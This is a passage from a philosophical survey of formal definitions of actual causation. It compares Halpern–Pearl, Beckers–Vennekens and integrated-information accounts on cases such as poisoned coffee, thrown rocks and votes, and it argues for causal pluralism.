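Considering normality also makes it hard to count good conduct as a cause. Suppose the trainee surgeon saves Victim while a supervisor stands ready to operate. In the witness neither of them operates, which is less normal than a surgeon doing the job, so the operation would not be a cause of Victim's survival. A referee raised the general form of this objection. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a dam that holds in abnormally heavy rain and so saves a town. If dams typically hold, the dam's holding is not a cause of the town's escape. They suggest that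 what is typical for a dam could depend on the rain, so that breaking would not be atypical in such a storm. One could say something similar about surgeons, but in both cases we would be choosing what counts as typical to get the verdict we want.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that normality makes actual causation partly subjective and dependent on context. They argue that the causal structure the equations describe is objective, and that actual causation is a more specialised notion people use to assign responsibility after the fact. Normality also lets them rank causes. The hot weather is a better cause of the flowers' death than the neighbour's failure to water them if cool weather is more normal than a neighbour who waters other people's flowers. Someone who wants to know what killed Victim, and isn't interested in responsibility, has less reason to accept a partly subjective definition.

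### Whether the antidote neutralised anything

Halpern thinks that adding a variable is arguably a better way to deal with Careful Antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock give one in a footnote, for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

Neutralised = Poison and Antidote  
Dies = Poison and not Neutralised

The lack of poison guarantees by itself that Neutralised is 0, so the antidote contributes nothing to Victim's survival. It is therefore not a cause under any of the five definitions, and under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition it is not part of a cause either.

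The new variable plays the same role as OnlyB did for simultaneous rocks, where it wrongly excluded Billy's throw. It is justified in the coffee case because the antidote never had any poison to act on, so the model leaves out nothing that happened. It is not justified in the rock case because Billy's rock did strike the bottle, and the model leaves that out.

Careful Poisoning is harder, because there the antidote did neutralise the poison. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause, and adding variables cannot change this if the relations among the old variables are preserved. Halpern suspected in 2014 that normality might solve some examples that extra variables cannot, and this is one such example for the modified definition. Counterfactual NESS also counts the antidote as a cause.

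Structural simplification changes its answer. One can no longer remove the arrow from Poison to Dies, because Poison also affects Dies through Neutralised. No other arrow can go, and in the full model Victim survives with or without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. This looks like an improvement until one makes the same addition to the assassins. Let Alone be 1 if Victim is hit by Trainee's bullet and no other:

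Alone = Trainee and not Supervisor  
Victim = Alone or Supervisor  
Supervisor = not Trainee

By the same reasoning, Trainee's shot is no longer a cause of Victim's death. The variable describes something that plainly happened, so a defender of the definition needs a reason to leave it out.

### Whether Assassin backed out first

Beckers and Vennekens treat Careful Antidote as late preemption. Their variable L represents whether the coffee is lethal, with L = Poison and not Antidote. If Assassin backs out first, L is 0 from then on, so the antidote, which arrives later, produces nothing. They rely on timing because they see "no obvious candidates" for an extra variable, but Neutralised is a candidate, and adding it makes the timing unnecessary.

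The two remedies give different results if the order changes. Under Beckers and Vennekens's definition, the antidote is a cause of survival if Bodyguard adds it before Assassin backs out. If nobody can tell which came first, the antidote and Assassin's backing out are both causes. When the model includes the chemistry through Neutralised, the antidote is not a cause under the same definition, whatever the order. This is because their principle Contributing requires a cause to contribute to the effect, and the antidote doesn't.

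They admit that their verdict can sound wrong. If Bodyguard acts first and Victim then decides not to drink the coffee, the antidote is still a cause of Victim's not dying. They reply that Victim's death must have been prevented at some particular moment, and that the first event sufficient to prevent it should get the credit. To support this, they imagine that the coffee is already poisonous and that Assassin and Bodyguard each add an effective antidote. Everyone would then credit whichever antidote came first. But the first antidote in that story neutralises real poison, whereas nobody poisons the coffee in Careful Antidote. The comparison therefore assumes that a threat which never materialised still needed preventing.

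Timing doesn't rule out the antidote as a cause in Careful Poisoning, because the antidote came first and acted on the poison. Beckers and Vennekens rule it out with Asymmetry instead, which means they must treat Trainee's shot the same way. They explain the intuition that the antidote is a cause as doubt that Buddy would have held back the poison without it. If Buddy might have added the poison without waiting for the antidote, there is a possible story in which Victim would have died, and the antidote becomes a cause.

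### Changing one's mind about the verdict

The remaining response is to revise the common verdict. Beckers and Vennekens hope that showing which principles apply to similar stories can turn "unreflective intuitions into informed judgments". Someone who prefers Counterfactual NESS or structural simplification has more to revise, since both definitions count the antidote as a cause in both stories when the models leave out Neutralised.

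The revision is easier for Careful Poisoning. The coffee contained a lethal poison, the antidote neutralised it, and Victim drank the mixture and lived. A chemist who analysed the cup without knowing about the conspiracy would say that the antidote had saved Victim's life. People hesitate because Assistant's act also brought about the danger, but one can say that separately without denying that the antidote neutralised the poison. In Careful Antidote, the chemist would find an antidote but no poison, and would have no reason to think that the antidote had saved anyone.

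## Whether principles can replace intuitions

Beckers and Vennekens offer their principles as a way out of the cycle of conjecture, counterexample and repair. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, who derive a definition from quite different principles in *What caused what?* (2017; journal version 2019), are not convinced. In a footnote, they put "principles" in quotation marks and describe Beckers and Vennekens's four as derived from typical problem cases.

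### Where the examples come in

The principles do originate in examples. Dependence comes from the story in which only Suzy throws, Contributing from the two rocks that strike together, Preemption from the rock that arrives late, and Asymmetry from the railway switch. Beckers and Vennekens also rely on examples later. Some rival definitions violate Contributing in models of the major and the sergeant, and they respond that most authors think those definitions get the story wrong. They use the story about Billy's mood to choose between two versions of the final condition. At the end, they check the definition against every example in nine earlier works by Hall, Hitchcock, Halpern, Pearl and Weslake, and report that it handles them all.

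If the principles only summarise verdicts, they can't justify them. Someone who thinks that flipping the switch did cause the train's arrival lacks the main reason for accepting Asymmetry, which was that the flip was not a cause. Glymour's complaint about the number of possible cases applies here too, because a principle covers every causal model and one story about a railway is a very small sample of them.

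Beckers and Vennekens still rely on intuitions, but they think some are more reliable than others. Everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle when only she threw, but people are unsure whether Bodyguard's antidote saved anyone when nobody had poisoned the coffee, and their verdicts on similar stories conflict. So Beckers and Vennekens take their principles from simple stories on which people agree and use them to settle the others, which means they are "not forced to seek recourse in intuitions" for every answer.

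This is close to reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in ethics, in which one adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit each other. Beckers and Vennekens kept Asymmetry and asked readers to reconsider their verdict on Trainee's shot, but Beckers later kept the verdict and gave up Asymmetry.

The argument is circular only where the same verdict both supports a principle and follows from it. The verdict about the switch does both, so the definition's success with that case is no evidence for the definition. The argument isn't circular for Careful Poisoning, where Buddy adds poison to the coffee only because the antidote is already there. Anyone who accepts Asymmetry because of the switch has a reason to deny that this antidote saved Victim, and that reason doesn't depend on their intuition about Careful Poisoning.

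Some of the support for the principles also comes from outside the examples. Preemption rests on the general belief that causes don't come after their effects. Beckers and Vennekens defend a weaker version of Contributing by arguing that if the equations give C no way of contributing to E in any context, then C never affects E under any circumstances. They also cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others, which are better evidence than a theorist's own reaction, though still evidence about intuitions.

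They also answer that a critic can see which premise to reject. Suppose you think the flip was a cause, and so drop Asymmetry. Production then satisfies the remaining three principles, because every event an effect depends on produces it, every producer contributes, and no producer arrives too late. If you define causation as production, the flip counts as a cause, and so does Trainee's shot, even if there is no doubt about Supervisor's aim. But production is transitive, so you must also say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, which you may find unacceptable.

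The older method gives a critic less to work with. When Halpern and Pearl strengthened part (b) of AC2 to handle the prisoner example, in which a loaded gun is never fired, a reader could dispute the verdict about the gun, but there was no general claim about causation to dispute. Beckers and Vennekens use the same kind of evidence as their predecessors, but they improve on the older method by making the steps from evidence to verdicts explicit and by making it possible to prove things about those steps, such as that Dependence, Asymmetry and Transitivity can't all be true.

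### Five principles from a theory of consciousness

A harder problem for the method is that people can start from different principles. Albantakis and colleagues take theirs from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who is one of the paper's authors. They want to analyse neural networks, logic gates and brain circuits, where nobody has intuitions about which combination of signals made a unit switch on. Their account looks at a system at two successive moments, and rests on five principles:

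- **Realization.** The change from the earlier state to the later one must be possible, and only what actually happened can be a cause or an effect.
- **Composition.** A combination of facts can be a cause or an effect, just as a single fact can.
- **Information.** A cause and its effect must each make the other more probable.
- **Integration.** A combination counts only if it does more than its parts do separately.
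- **Exclusion.** An event has at most one cause and at most one effect, though either may be a combination. The strongest candidate wins.

To measure strength, they treat every combination of earlier values as equally likely, however likely it really was, because they think the odds beforehand have no bearing on what caused what. They then ask how much more probable the candidate cause becomes once we know that the effect happened. For a single effect, the strength in bits is

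log₂ (probability of the candidate given the effect ÷ probability of the candidate).

For an effect that combines several variables, one also has to subtract what the parts would tell us about the cause separately.

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and it breaks. Each child could either throw or not, which gives four combinations. Each child throws in half of them, and both throw in a quarter. In the OR case either rock is enough to break the bottle, and in the AND case it takes both.

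| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which the bottle breaks | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Probability that Suzy threw, given that it broke | 2/3 | 1 |
| Strength of Suzy's throw | log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Probability that both threw, given that it broke | 1/3 | 1 |
| Strength of the pair | log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

Billy's throw has the same strength as Suzy's in each case. In the AND case the pair of throws is strongest, so the pair is the cause. In the OR case each throw is as strong as the pair. The pair is ruled out because a smaller candidate is preferred to a larger one of equal strength. Exclusion allows only one cause, so either Suzy's throw or Billy's caused the shattering, and it is undetermined which.

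No other definition discussed so far gives this answer.

| Definition | OR: either rock is enough | AND: both rocks are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | neither throw | each throw |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | the pair | each throw |
| Beckers–Vennekens | each throw | each throw |
| Albantakis and colleagues | one throw, undetermined which | the pair |

Albantakis and colleagues agree with Halpern that a definition should distinguish the two cases, but they think his gets them the wrong way round.

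### What Exclusion costs

It is odd to conclude, in the OR case, that one of the throws caused the shattering but neither in particular did. The rocks are alike in every respect, so no further fact could settle which throw was the cause. A court trying two huntsmen would learn nothing from being told that one of them, but neither in particular, had killed the victim. Albantakis and colleagues soften this by separating causes from effects. Each throw has the shattering as its effect, with a strength of 0.415 bits, even though the shattering has only one cause.

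Reading ordinary verdicts off the effects therefore works for the shattering, which each throw brought about, but it fails for the prisoner whom C shot while B held fire. If B's choice is left open, A's loading the gun raises the probability of death from 5/8 to 3/4, so the death is an effect of the loading, with a strength of about 0.26 bits, but only C's shot is the cause. If we instead treat B's holding fire as a fixed background condition, loading the gun has no effect. The account gets the cause right, but its notion of an effect includes the link between loading and death that the original Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted as causation.

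The argument for Exclusion is that without it, causes multiply. Suppose 11 people vote for a candidate who needs six votes. If every set of six were a cause of the victory, each voter would belong to 252 causes. Albantakis and colleagues therefore say that one set of six was the cause, but that it is undetermined which. Someone who thinks both rocks broke the bottle will find many overlapping causes more acceptable than a single cause that nothing identifies. So this disagreement about a principle depends on how people judge an example.

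Albantakis and colleagues say they care more about explanatory power and consistency than about intuitions, but they too report when a verdict is "in line with intuition". One such report, on the story of the vote on the ranch, is mistaken. A supplement to the paper gives the two votes for the round-up as the cause, as most people would, but in the main text's calculation those two votes tie at 1 bit with a set made up of the first vote and the three votes *against* the round-up. Beckers's preferred definition of 2021 also gave the wrong verdict on those three votes.

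For a single effect, the strength of a candidate cause is log₂ of the ratio of the effect's probability given the candidate to the effect's probability. The strength is greatest when the candidate guarantees the effect. So, in a deterministic model, the cause is always a set of actual facts that is sufficient for the effect and contains nothing superfluous. The members of such sets are exactly the facts that Beckers and Vennekens call direct contributors and that Wright would call necessary elements of a sufficient set. This explains why work on tort law, on examples of rocks thrown at bottles, and on a theory of consciousness has arrived at the same ingredients. The three approaches differ over what to do when there is more than one such set.

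That agreement covers only a single step from cause to effect. Albantakis and colleagues don't yet deal with chains, and they admit that this sidesteps late preemption. If Billy's rock arrives with Suzy's, they treat the case as overdetermination, and if it arrives later, it can't have caused a shattering that had already happened. Beckers and Vennekens use time in much the same way. The account also gives the values 0 and 1 no meaning of their own, so Careful Antidote, which has the same equation as the two rocks, gets the same verdict. On this account, either the unpoisoned coffee or the antidote caused Victim's survival, and it is undetermined which.

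### Several questions about one bottle

Halpern's and Albantakis's answers fit different practical questions. In a model with one equation, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition picks out the smallest changes that would have averted the outcome. When either rock is enough to break the bottle, saving the bottle requires stopping both children, so the cause is the pair of throws. Albantakis's account picks out the smallest sets of events that guarantee the outcome, and one rock is enough to guarantee that the bottle breaks.

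Which votes it is useful to call the cause of an election result depends on what someone needs to know. If a candidate wins by 8 votes to 3, any three of the eight votes are a cause under Halpern's definition, because switching three would have reversed the result. Albantakis and colleagues say that the cause is a set of six votes, because six secure a victory whatever the other voters do. They object that Halpern's number changes with the margin, although the candidate always needs six votes. But someone who wanted to overturn the result would need Halpern's number, while someone planning the next campaign would need to know that six votes are enough to win. A court judging several people who threw rocks together needs a third answer, that each throw contributed, because it has to decide about each person separately.

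This is an argument for pluralism, the view that no single definition of actual causation serves every purpose. Fischer has given its longest defense. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causes, and argues that people who use causal knowledge to decide what to do are better off with all three. This makes the railway switch less of a puzzle, since one can say that the flip changed the train's path without deciding whether it was a cause in some further sense. Hall's earlier pluralism, which had two concepts of causation, was based on conflicting principles instead of conflicting purposes.

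Beckers and Vennekens are closer to pluralism than their single definition suggests. In their view, production answers "How?", dependence answers "What if?", and causation answers "Why?". They hope to compare the role of causation in the sciences, history and ethics. A pluralist could accept all of this and ask only why the name "causation" should be reserved for the third relation.

There is also more than one way to understand what would have happened otherwise. Park and colleagues describe a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam, and ask how likely the student would have been to pass after attending. In their example, the probability is about 0.24 if somebody had forced the student to attend, 0.2 if we suppose that the student was seen to attend, and about 0.18 if the student had been left to choose again. They argue that people often reason about alternatives in which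 nobody intervenes, and that a theory of counterfactuals shouldn't have to be built on interventions. Nearly all definitions of actual causation that use causal models rely on the first kind of counterfactual, in which somebody intervenes. That kind suits a school deciding whether to make the class compulsory, but it is less clear that it suits every "would have" in a historian's account. If it doesn't, we may need more than one concept of cause because there is more than one kind of counterfactual.

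Someone who wants one definition can best reply that the different purposes share a core. For Beckers and Vennekens, actual causation lies somewhere between dependence and contribution. In models with one equation and two-valued variables, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the Beckers–Vennekens definition, Counterfactual NESS and structural simplification all fall within these limits if parts of causes count as causes.

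Albantakis's account agrees with the other definitions in clear cases. If the effect depends on a fact, every set of actual facts that guarantees the effect must include it, so that fact is part of the cause no matter how ties between candidate sets are broken. A fact that contributed nothing belongs to none of the candidate sets. All these definitions agree that Suzy broke the bottle when she alone threw, that Professor Smith and the assistant both helped to empty the desk of pens, and that a sneeze in another town had nothing to do with either. Lawyers, historians and engineers tracing faults can rely on these verdicts without first agreeing about what causal claims are for.

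The core is slightly smaller when a model has more than one equation. If C shoots the prisoner because B holds fire, A's loading of B's gun is part of a cause of death under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, although the loaded gun contributed nothing. The core also doesn't settle the cases that started the argument, because the two simultaneous throws, Trainee's shot and the flip of the switch each contributed to an effect that didn't depend on it. To settle those cases with a single definition, one would have to show that everyone who asks about causes shares a purpose, or that the same answer serves all their purposes.
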